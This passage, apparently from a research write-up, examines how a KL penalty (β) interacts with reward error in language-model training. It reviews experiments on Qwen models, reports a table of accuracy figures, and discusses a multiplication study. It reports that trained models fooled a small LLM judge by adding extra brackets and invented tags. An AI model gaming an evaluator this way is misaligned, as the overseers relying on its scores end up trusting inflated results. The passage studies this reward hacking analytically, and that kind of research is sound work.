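No published experiment appears to have added an error of known size to a language model's reward and measured the effect at several values of β. Such a test would need a pair of runs at each β, one with the error and one without. If the formula holds, the log odds of the poisoned region should differ by δ/β between the two runs.

Some experiments come close. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained Llama models with the same reward models at two KL coefficients, but with no planted error. Ackermann and colleagues compared training without a penalty to training with β = 0.05 on school mathematics problems. They used either a rule that checked the answer or a small language model as a judge, which the trained model could fool with extra brackets and invented tags. Accuracy on test questions was:

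| Model and source of reward | No penalty | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, rule | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rule | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, judge | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, judge | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The penalty reduced accuracy when the reward was reliable and increased accuracy when the reward was easy to exploit, as the sign rule would suggest. But these results cannot test the multiplier, because nobody measured the size of the judge's errors or the probability the reference model gave to the answers the judge scored too highly.

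The multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues allows a more exact comparison because the reward error is known and stayed fixed while the researchers varied β. When each question had its own accepted wrong answer, the small network they trained reached 82.1% accuracy at β = 0.3. This closely matches the formula, which gives about 82% when the tilt is applied to the probabilities that the starting model had learned to imitate. Without a penalty, accuracy was 97.8%, well above the formula's limit of about 87%. That limit holds at any β because, at the exact optimum, the accepted wrong answers keep their original share of all accepted answers.
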